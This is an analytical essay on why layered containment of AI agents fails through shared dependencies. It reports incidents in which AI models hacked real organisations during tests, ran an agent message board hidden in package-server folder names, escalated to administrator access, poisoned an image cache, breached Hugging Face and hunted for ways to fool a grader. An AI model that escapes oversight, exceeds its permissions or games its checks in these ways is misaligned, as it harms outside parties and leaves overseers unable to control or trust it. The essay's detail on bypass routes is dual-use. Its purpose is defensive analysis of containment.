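According to Aqua Security (2026), the attack had begun weeks earlier, in late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation and took a privileged access token. The team disclosed that incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. Mondoo explains that an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new credentials as the team created them, over a window of a few days. If so, the order in which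 the team replaced and cancelled credentials helped the attackers keep their access, whereas Microsoft's consumer login system had suffered from too few key changes.

The attack was a common cause of failure for Trivy's users because the same stolen access let the attackers change all three pieces of software. Using one to install or check another therefore gave no protection. The scanner also ran in the same environment that held the pipeline's secrets. NHS Digital, which issues security alerts for England's health service, advised treating any pipeline that had run an affected version as fully compromised and resetting all its secrets.

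The coding agent's company would have been badly exposed. Its pipeline applies the settings for all four layers. If the pipeline holds the administrator credential that can edit those settings, an attacker who compromised a scanner added there to strengthen the admission layer could steal the credential and change the rules in every layer. The company could avoid this by scanning images in a separate job that has no deployment credentials and passes on only the result. A compromised scanner might still approve a bad image, but it could not rewrite the network rules.

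Egress rules on the pipeline might also have kept the stolen credentials from leaving, unless the attackers could collect them through a service the pipeline has to reach, such as GitHub.

### How well does the common-cause reading fit?

The five cases fit the common-cause description to different degrees, and several contain more than one kind of failure.

| Case | What was shared | What failed or was exposed | What held | Best description |
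|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | An account that could read and decrypt data | Firewall, data permissions, encryption | Tokenised fields | Cascade into a common cause, with alerting largely missing |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | A signing key that worked for many customers | Login checks at 22 organisations | The State Department's alert | Common cause across customers, separate faults inside Microsoft |
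| Entra ID, 2025 | A token type exempt from normal controls | Access rules, revocation, logs of reads, tenant boundary | Most logs of changes | Common cause, plus a separate flaw at the boundary |
| Ingress-nginx, 2025 | A component that checked rules and could read all secrets | Admission check, then access to secrets | Network rules, where they shielded the check | Cascade, with authentication missing |
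| Trivy, 2026 | Publishing access to three tools, and pipelines full of secrets | Scanner, add-ons, users' credentials | Probably pipelines that fixed the code by fingerprint | Cascade at the supplier, common cause for users |

The same attack can be a sequence of events for a supplier and a single event for its customers. Aqua Security had several chances to interrupt the Trivy attack, but for a customer it was one outside event that affected everything the pipeline could reach. A containment team that buys its identity service or scanner from a supplier is in the customer's position. It can't interrupt the sequence of failures at the supplier, so it has to limit what an attacker could reach through them.

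These cases cannot be used to estimate a beta factor. People investigated them because they were so serious, and nobody publishes a comparable count of stolen credentials that the next layer stopped. The cases do show which shared parts can open several layers.

For the coding agent, the obvious candidate is the administrator credential. Moving the network rules to their own repository and pipeline, with a different administrator, cut the estimated joint miss rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Suppose the company makes this move but keeps a single administrator credential that can edit all four layers, and the agent gets hold of it on one attempt in 5,000. The total failure rate is 0.001 + 0.0002 before the move, or about one in 830, and 0.00001 + 0.0002 after it, or about one in 4,800. The shared credential reduces the improvement from a hundredfold to less than sixfold.

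## How do shared operators and assumptions defeat separate controls?

The same people can run all of a company's containment layers even when the layers have separate credentials, repositories and pipelines. Suppose the coding agent's company requires two engineers to approve every change to the network rules, and each wrongly approves one harmful change in 100. If they err independently, one harmful change in 10,000 gets past both. But two engineers who review the same change often work in the same team, learned the job from the same colleagues and read the same description of its purpose, so they may miss the same problems.

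A person who checks a change twice will tend to repeat the misreading that caused the first mistake. Two people on the same team can both miss a problem because the second sees the first one's approval and reads less carefully. Hiding the first verdict prevents this, but shared training may still leave both engineers unaware that Kubernetes network rules usually don't apply to pods on the host machine's network. If both rely on a ticket that wrongly describes the cluster as having no route to the internet, they could each read every line independently and still approve an open egress rule as harmless.

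### A formula for the second check

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear plants, gave analysts a way to quantify dependence between two tasks, whether one person does both or different people do them. Swain and Guttmann regarded dependence between the small steps of a job as the normal case, so an analyst who assumes independence has to justify it.

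The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence by judging how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the handbook's formulas for the chance that the second check fails once the first has failed. In these formulas, k is the chance that the second check fails when nothing links it to the first. The last two columns apply the formulas to the two engineers, with k = 0.01.

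| Dependence | Chance that the second fails after the first | With k = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Moderate dependence therefore raises the second engineer's chance of failing from 0.01 to about 0.15, and the chance that both fail about fifteenfold.

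The five formulas are versions of one:

P(second fails | first fails) = a + (1 − a)k

The weight a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It works much like the beta factor. When the first check fails, the second repeats the failure in a fraction a of cases and works independently in the rest. With moderate dependence (a = 1/7), the second engineer therefore misses at least one in seven of the first one's errors, however skilled both are. If better training cut each engineer's error rate to one in 1,000, both would fail on about one harmful change in 7,000, compared with one in a million if their errors were independent.

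Yang and Park, who study reactor safety in South Korea, write that Swain and Guttmann assigned the weights without a documented technical reason. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park have made a first attempt at measuring the weights, using student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. If the first action failed in w trials and both actions failed in m of those, then

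a = (m − wk) / [w(1 − k)]

Eight example pairs of actions gave weights between 20% and 100%, all above the handbook's 14% for moderate dependence. These estimates are probably too high. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. Yang and Park also took their k of 0.001 from another method, because they assumed that earlier mistakes had affected every action in the experiment. But the students failed at the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. If they would have failed at the second action a quarter of the time anyway, one pair's weight would drop from 25% to zero.

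One preliminary result bears on how to split work between reviewers. The weight was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different parts of the control interface, but about 28 points higher when they called for different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that this is because a diagnosis and the action based on it are one continuous task. Similarly, an engineer who writes an egress rule from a colleague's description of the network will inherit any mistake in the description, even though the two have different jobs.

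For containment, the formulas are more useful as a warning of how large the effect of dependence can be than as a source of exact numbers. A company could estimate its own weight, a, by planting harmful changes. If the first engineer misses 20 of them, and a second engineer who normally misses 2% alone misses six of those 20, then a is about 0.29. That would put the pair between moderate and high dependence, although 20 cases leave a wide margin of error.

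### Approvals that run together

The same person often makes many checks in a row. Claude Code originally asked for the user's permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, but most of the requests were presumably harmless, so this figure doesn't measure how often users missed a harmful one. More worryingly, Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each prompt the more prompts they saw, and that this fatigue set in within weeks.

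Habituation can make successive approvals fail together, because a user who has stopped reading the prompts approves them all. Suppose a harmful task takes three steps and the user has to approve each one. In one session out of five, the user is no longer reading and approves everything. In the rest, the user is attentive and wrongly approves one harmful step in ten. Averaged over all sessions, the user approves 28% of harmful steps. If the three approvals were independent, all three steps would go through 2.2% of the time, but they actually go through about 20% of the time. Requiring a fourth approval would barely change the 20% figure, and the extra prompts could make inattentive sessions more common.

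Even if an agent doesn't plan it, dozens of ordinary requests to run tests can tire a user before one that needs scrutiny. The fatigue also affects other layers if the same person reviews the agent's code changes and answers the network alerts.

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox that let the agent work freely within set limits, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. Those limits hold even when the user is tired. Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to watch the general direction of the work rather than each step. This is a sensible way to supervise a long task, but it does little to stop a single command that causes immediate damage.

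Specialist reviewers can also approve things they should stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a process in which monitors flagged faulty training environments and a person ruled on each flag. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Fatigue may not have been the reason, but a backlog means that the same hurried people review every waiting flag.

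### Seven runs on an open network

A false assumption can be harder to notice than a tired reviewer, because careful people can hold it too. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its models had attacked real organisations during tests that everyone involved had thought were isolated from the internet.

Anthropic began looking through its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, across three incidents, a Claude model got into an outside organisation's systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs and four different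 models, and one outside partner, Irregular, had built all the tests.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. The machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed until the July review.

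In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its fictional target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. In four runs the model broke into the real company's systems, where it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes an overlap between a fictional web domain and a real one to human error.

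Claude Mythos 5 read in its exercise materials that staff at the fictional company installed a certain Python package. No package by that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model opened an account there and published a malicious one. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to enter that security company's database.

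The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, as configured. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, inferred that the neighbouring machines belonged to other contestants in the exercise, and broke into one company's system. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving the target a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. In the meantime, it broke into an outside party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information.

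The rate of six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure the chance that a model will attack a real system when the network is open, because many of the runs may never have used the internet. Four of the six also followed from one coincidence of names, so they are closer to one event than to four independent ones.

### How one assumption reached every control

Both companies assumed the test environment was sealed, so nobody checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs in real time. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. Testers normally remove these filters to measure what a model can do, which is safe only if the containment works. The mistaken belief that the network was sealed had therefore justified leaving out another layer of protection. Anthropic conceded in August that it had largely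 relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic then passed the assumption to the models by stating in the prompt, "You do not have internet access," which was false once the network was open. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would have remained valid. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions and to state which targets and actions are in scope.

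Better wording would have helped only partly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes experiments that replayed parts of the transcripts with changes. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The models continued to reason from the assumption. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, and never seriously reconsidered. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. The research model ran tests and reasoned about them at length, but concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

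Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network. That would have been a fair inference in a properly sealed environment, but this network was open, and the model took its access to the company as permission.

The assumption also weakened the review. Anthropic's later tests indicated that one monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation. The first search for incidents depended on knowing which runs could have reached the internet, and it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

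After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It first searched them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. AI judges often miss the same cases, so a clean result from a model in the same family is weaker evidence than one from an unrelated reviewer. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation.

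Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with the same supplier, Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. That explains how the models got online, but not why they continued once they were there.

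### Two explanations from the same company

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). The company argued that the models had been misinformed and that it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

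In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The July explanation had thus relied partly on the models' own account of their situation, even though that account was in doubt.

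The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model said it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays either way.

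When Mythos 5 was told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This gives the July explanation some support, because it suggests that an accurate briefing would have made a difference, but the correction had to be this explicit to work.

The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had looked, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. But when researchers gave it a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. Together with the failed command in the January incident, this points to another shared condition, a task the model could not complete and had no working way to abandon.

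Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether it had permission than on whether the target seemed real. With further proof that the company was real, it behaved about the same and took some action against the target in roughly two-thirds of replays. A banner forbidding access cut that share to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The models therefore did not all share one false belief, since Mythos 5 and the research model misjudged whether the systems were real and Opus 4.7 misjudged whether it was allowed to attack them.

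These experiments are limited because the researchers edited transcripts midway through, so a model may have behaved badly because it had already done so earlier in the transcript. They also used other AI models to simulate replies and grade the results. Tools for reading the models' internal states gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic also built new simulations of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three did so only after correctly treating at least part of the situation as fake.

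The July explanation identified one common cause, the misunderstanding with Irregular, which closing the network would remove. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but the September findings add a second cause, the models' tendency to explain away unwelcome evidence, which can undermine any control that relies on a model to judge its own situation. Models with this tendency will also show it in other companies' test environments.

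The September account fits the evidence better. A separate case also counts against a purely operational explanation. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in a test where the institute had given it access deliberately, rather than by leaving a connection open by mistake.

The two causes also make each other worse, which matters for any estimate that counts the model's good judgement as a layer. Suppose a test network is accidentally open in one run in 1,000, and a correctly informed model would decline nine out of ten opportunities to attack an outside system. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one attack in 10,000 runs. But when the network is accidentally open, the model has probably been told that it is closed. If it declines only one opportunity in five under that false belief, the rate is eight attacks in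 10,000 runs.

To measure the model's restraint under those conditions, testers have to give it a briefing that is wrong. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It has since added a misconfigured exercise of this kind to its pre-release model tests.

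## How did one shared package server let OpenAI's agents out?

Anthropic's models had internet access on their test machines when they attacked outside organisations. OpenAI's test environment blocked agents from connecting to the internet directly, but the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a package server, which fetches software packages from the internet and passes them on. Between May and July 2026, agents found several ways to misuse that server. In July they used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

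### The intended containment

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Some tasks allowed no internet access, while others allowed web content through a gateway called WebCache, which applied central rules. Containers got software from internal servers instead of the public registries. The important one here was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

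The coding agent's company made a similar choice when it included a package mirror among the three services its agent is allowed to reach. A mirror reduces direct connections to the outside and makes installations more reliable.

The July break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. As testers usually do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages through the internal server. An internal research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never meant to release it.

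OpenAI also did not run the systems it uses to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble on these tests, as its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this incident in view.

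### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble started in ordinary training runs. On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, wrote a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, turning the server into a message board. They could do this without hacking because the credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files.

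On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to make it send requests to the internet for them, helped partly by other agents' posts. Some agents also got out through WebCache that day and built a relay on Hugging Face's platform, though OpenAI found no link between that episode and the July attack. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

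On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found another flaw that gave their shared credential administrator rights. They created their own administrator accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool detected something probing machines across the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, so it continued. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

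OpenAI responded only after the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. Investigators then found the unauthorised administrator account and the plugins. OpenAI took the server offline, had a rebuilt one running early on 6 July, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server started.

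On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

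OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. Its responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They cut the research containers off from Artifactory and later removed the server from that environment.

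### One server, four layers

Artifactory had a part in all four layers of the containment, and agents misused each part.

| Layer | What the server provided | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Access through a credential that many workloads shared | Turned the credential into administrator access |
| Permission | Storage that ordinary users could write to | Exchanged messages, files and stolen credentials |
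| Network | A permitted connection to a machine that could fetch outside content | Made it fetch whatever they asked for |
| Admission | A cache of trusted software images | Stored their own image under a trusted name |

The last of these did the least damage. From 9 July, agents exploited a flaw that made Artifactory save their image under a trusted image's name. This left the admission layer open, because a container that OpenAI then started or restarted from that name could have run the agents' code. The agent behind the attempt was trying to pass its test by taking over the machine it was supposed to hack. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had pulled or run the poisoned image, and this episode did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack.

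OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another as well as from the internet, so that anything one agent discovered would be lost when its run ended. The message board removed that isolation weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Few people would have counted the isolation as a containment layer, so a list of security controls would understate the harm the storage did.

### What the rebuild left in place

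On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI addressed the problems its investigators had found. It took the shared credential away from new workloads, blocked the route to administrator access and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. At first this seemed to work. On the afternoon of 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed.

The new server still ran the same software, had its own internet connection and was within reach of the containers. Agents soon made it send outside requests again. Removing the shared credential had closed one way of writing to the server, but anyone could still create folders without logging in. Agents discovered this and wrote their messages in the folder names.

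In reliability terms, OpenAI had repaired root causes but kept the coupling factor. Its leaders were not aware of the message board at the time, even though a team had noticed it in May and responders had described it on 27 June. They treated the problem as a break-in to a server and repaired the server. If they had recognized that the boundary between agents and the internet depended on that one machine, they might have asked whether the agents should be able to reach it at all.

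Wiping the server also could not erase what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board and the unintended internet access existed. It later found that the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often over part of that training, and that tasks had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. It is therefore plausible that the model was already inclined to look for such openings when it started using the rebuilt server. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar model trained without those openings, so the size of the effect is unknown.

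Agents kept exploiting the server after the Hugging Face attack. On 13 July they ran code on it and stole the key it used to sign access tokens. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model found leftover key material in a part of the cache that anyone could read, and used it to make themselves administrators. They then took over the machine the server ran on, gained control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert less than three hours earlier. The package server had therefore given the agents a route to the detection system as well, though there is no report that they used these credentials.

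### Common cause, cascade or bypass?

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) takes a security engineer's view and blames a familiar isolation mistake, in which every agent could reach one shared component with network access. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how the layers failed, and which repair would have worked depends on that.

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls denied the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory, the shared package server. This bypassed the network controls, which worked as OpenAI intended by blocking the forbidden connection and allowing the approved one to Artifactory. The server malfunctioned, because it should have fetched only packages.

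Parts of the incident were cascades. On 26 June, one flaw gave agents administrator access, which let them install plugins, and the plugins let them run commands.

The network layer could fail without a takeover of the accounts. In the spring, the agents reached the internet a month before they became administrators. The rebuild came close to testing whether the whole escape was a cascade that began in the identity layer, because it removed the shared credential and blocked the route to administrator access. If the escape had been such a cascade, those changes should have kept the agents offline, but they were back on the internet on 8 July, five days before they regained administrator access.

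Whether to call this a common-cause failure depends on what counts as the cause. ISO's definition requires a single event or root cause, but agents exploited several separate flaws to reach the internet, become administrators and poison the image cache. No single patch would have fixed them all. The layers shared the server, which makes it a coupling factor. ISO's definition fits better once agents controlled the server, because that single event gave them its accounts, stored files and cached images all at once.

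The package server is best described as a shared dependency with many flaws, which let agents bypass a working network layer. A team that takes "common cause" to mean a single bug to fix would repeat the mistake of 6 July. Removing the server eliminated all its flaws at once, including those nobody had found, and OpenAI has since begun redesigning the environment around separate layers of isolation.

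### How discoveries passed from run to run

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in parallel. About 1,200 of them found the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

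Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server return private files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and it spread within hours. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

The group also kept what agents had learned after those agents were gone. The agent that started the board met a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and sent it a file of notes. The newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Another agent volunteered for an experiment that might have reset its machine, and never came back. The others concluded that the damage was permanent and posted a warning not to repeat the test. Sharing results let the group learn from an experiment that ended an agent's run, which an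 agent working alone could not have done.

Sharing findings can greatly weaken containment even if no single agent becomes more capable. Suppose an escape takes three steps and each agent has a 1% chance of working out any one of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of working out all three, so the chance that any of 1,200 separate agents gets out is about 0.12%. If the agents share their findings, only one of them has to work out each step. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 works out a given step is above 99.99%, so an escape is almost certain.

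OpenAI concluded that agents facing several independent controls "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite". The message board suggests that this is too strong, because agents whose partial progress survives from one run to the next can work out how to defeat the controls one at a time, over days or weeks, and then combine the results.

The search also lasted longer than necessary. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to compute the flags for their tests. But they wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the flags, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. Most of the agents that METR sampled seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this grader. Impossible tasks also prolonged the search. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

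The transcripts METR studied were so long that its researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The researchers found that these assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that the assistants had lied. This probably has little effect on the message counts, but it could make the classification of motives much less reliable. METR also cautions that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped, since agents duplicated work, got in each other's way and never found a general method of fooling the grader during the period studied.

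### What a miss rate means when an agent searches

A layer that misses one attempt in 100 might fail at random, giving every attempt a 1% chance of success, or it might always stop 99 kinds of action and never stop the hundredth. These two kinds of layer have the same miss rate if attempts are spread evenly across the 100 kinds of action. An agent that tries each action once is certain to get past the second layer within 100 attempts, and can then succeed every time by repeating the one that worked. Against the first layer, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and each further attempt still has only a 1% chance.

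Real layers are often closer to the second kind, since a rule that misses a command once will miss it every time. Yang's set of rules and an AI judge both missed the same 7 of 560 harmful actions. An agent trying those actions in random order would reach one of the seven after about 70 tries on average. This is only a rough guide, because not every harmful action would serve an agent's particular goal.

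The same distinction applies to a whole environment. Let q be the probability that its configuration contains a way out, and let s be the probability that one attempt finds the way out if it exists. After n attempts,

P(escape) = q × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

Suppose q and s are both 0.01. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Over 1,000 attempts, the risk is about 1%, because in 99% of configurations there is nothing to find, however long the agent looks. Treating the attempts as independent would wrongly give 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%.

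| Attempts | Risk if attempts were independent | Actual overall risk | Risk where a way out exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | above 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% | practically certain |

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the overall risk here, whereas assuming that layers are independent usually understates it. But if a company's configuration is among the 1%, an escape within 1,000 attempts is nearly certain.

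After many attempts, the chance of escape depends almost entirely on q. Making a way out harder to find only delays escape. If s falls tenfold, to 0.001, the chance of escape where a way out exists drops to 63% after 1,000 attempts, but is still above 99.99% after 10,000. Tens of thousands of agents ran for days in OpenAI's environment, so their search was at least on that scale.

Copying 100 deployments from one template makes it less likely that any of them is open than configuring each separately, but if one is open, they all are. The same is true of the ten services that share one token-checking library. The expected number of open deployments is the same either way. The template is therefore better for a company that cannot tolerate a single escape, and worse for one that could survive one escape but not 100.

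The formula also shows how much a clean test record lowers the probability that a way out exists. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident. If a tester who is as good at searching as the agent makes 1,000 attempts and finds nothing, the probability falls from 1% to less than one in two million. If each of the tester's attempts is 100 times less likely to find a way out, it falls only to about 0.9%. The three failed requests on 6 July were even weaker evidence that no way out existed.

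### Can a deliberate attack have a probability?

Many security engineers reject calculations like these. They argue that equipment wears out by chance, while an attacker chooses what to do. They also argue that the events that matter happen only once, so nobody can rerun the summer of 2026 to measure how often agents would escape.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) compares this objection with an older one about software. Engineers used to say that software failures were systematic and therefore had no probability, because a program that fails on one input will fail on it every time. But nobody knows all of a program's faults or which inputs will arrive next, so its failures are still uncertain. Likewise, even when attacks are deliberate, a system's owner can't know when the next one will succeed, because the owner is uncertain about the attacker, who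 is also uncertain about the system.

On this view, a probability expresses how strongly someone has reason to believe something, and it does not require many repeated trials. Littlewood and Strigini add that anyone who calls a system "sufficiently secure" is already making such a judgement, without laying out its parts for others to examine. A calculation can show that one design is better than another over a wide range of assumptions, but they do not promise accurate forecasts. For example, they consider it close to impossible to extrapolate from past data to a one-off attack by a hostile government.

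They also limit the claim. Once an attacker has found a hole, intrusions may follow a different pattern, because the attacker can exploit it intensively until someone closes it. They therefore suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion, and treating later ones as a separate series if the owner fixes each hole. In software, the gaps between failures in such a series often lengthen as engineers remove faults. At OpenAI the gap shrank. Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April and reached the internet through it 36 days later, but after the rebuild they needed less than two days. The two periods involved different tasks and numbers of agents, so comparing them isn't a fair test of the repairs, but it does show that a repair record means little when the search for holes is changing.

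The use of averages is a more serious problem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how often two intrusion detectors both miss an attack by weighting each kind of attack by how often it occurs, but they acknowledge that attackers control that mix. Suppose two layers together miss one attempt in 200 for most kinds of attack, but one in four for a rare kind that makes up 1% of past attempts. Their average joint miss rate is about one in 134. An agent that discovers the rare kind and uses only that will succeed one time in four, over 30 times the average rate, although neither layer has changed.

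Littlewood and Strigini's advice to measure performance separately for each category of attack helps with this. A cautious team can treat the better layer's miss rate in each category as the upper limit on joint misses, and plan for the highest of these limits. That figure holds even if the agent's habits change, provided the list of categories is complete. A list drawn up before May 2026 would probably not have included messages hidden in the folder names of a package server.

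The objection therefore applies to an average miss rate, because a rate measured on attempts that nobody adapted poorly predicts how well an agent will do when it searches for a way out. The probability that a way out exists is still meaningful, because it describes uncertainty about the system and does not depend on the agent's intentions.

That probability should also rise when someone finds a flaw, even after a patch. Suppose 10% of server products are weak, meaning agents have a 90% chance of finding a usable flaw in a given week, and the rest are sound, with a 5% chance. Agents then have a 13.5% chance of finding a flaw in the first week of tests. If they find one, the chance that the product is weak rises from 10% to 67%. If the patch closes that flaw and affects no others, agents have a 62% chance of finding another the following week, more than four times the original figure.

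These numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning resembles the NRC's rule that when one component fails, the estimated risk that its counterparts will fail rises, even if they pass their tests. That reasoning would have been a reason to keep agents away from Artifactory when the tests resumed on 7 July, even though the known flaws had patches.

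## How can a team find the shared causes in its own system?

OpenAI's responders repaired known flaws in their package server without asking how many layers relied on it. A team can look for such shared parts before an incident. The team defines what counts as a failure of each layer, lists what each layer depends on, combines the two in a fault tree, and then breaks the shared parts to see which layers still work.

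### Define each layer's failure

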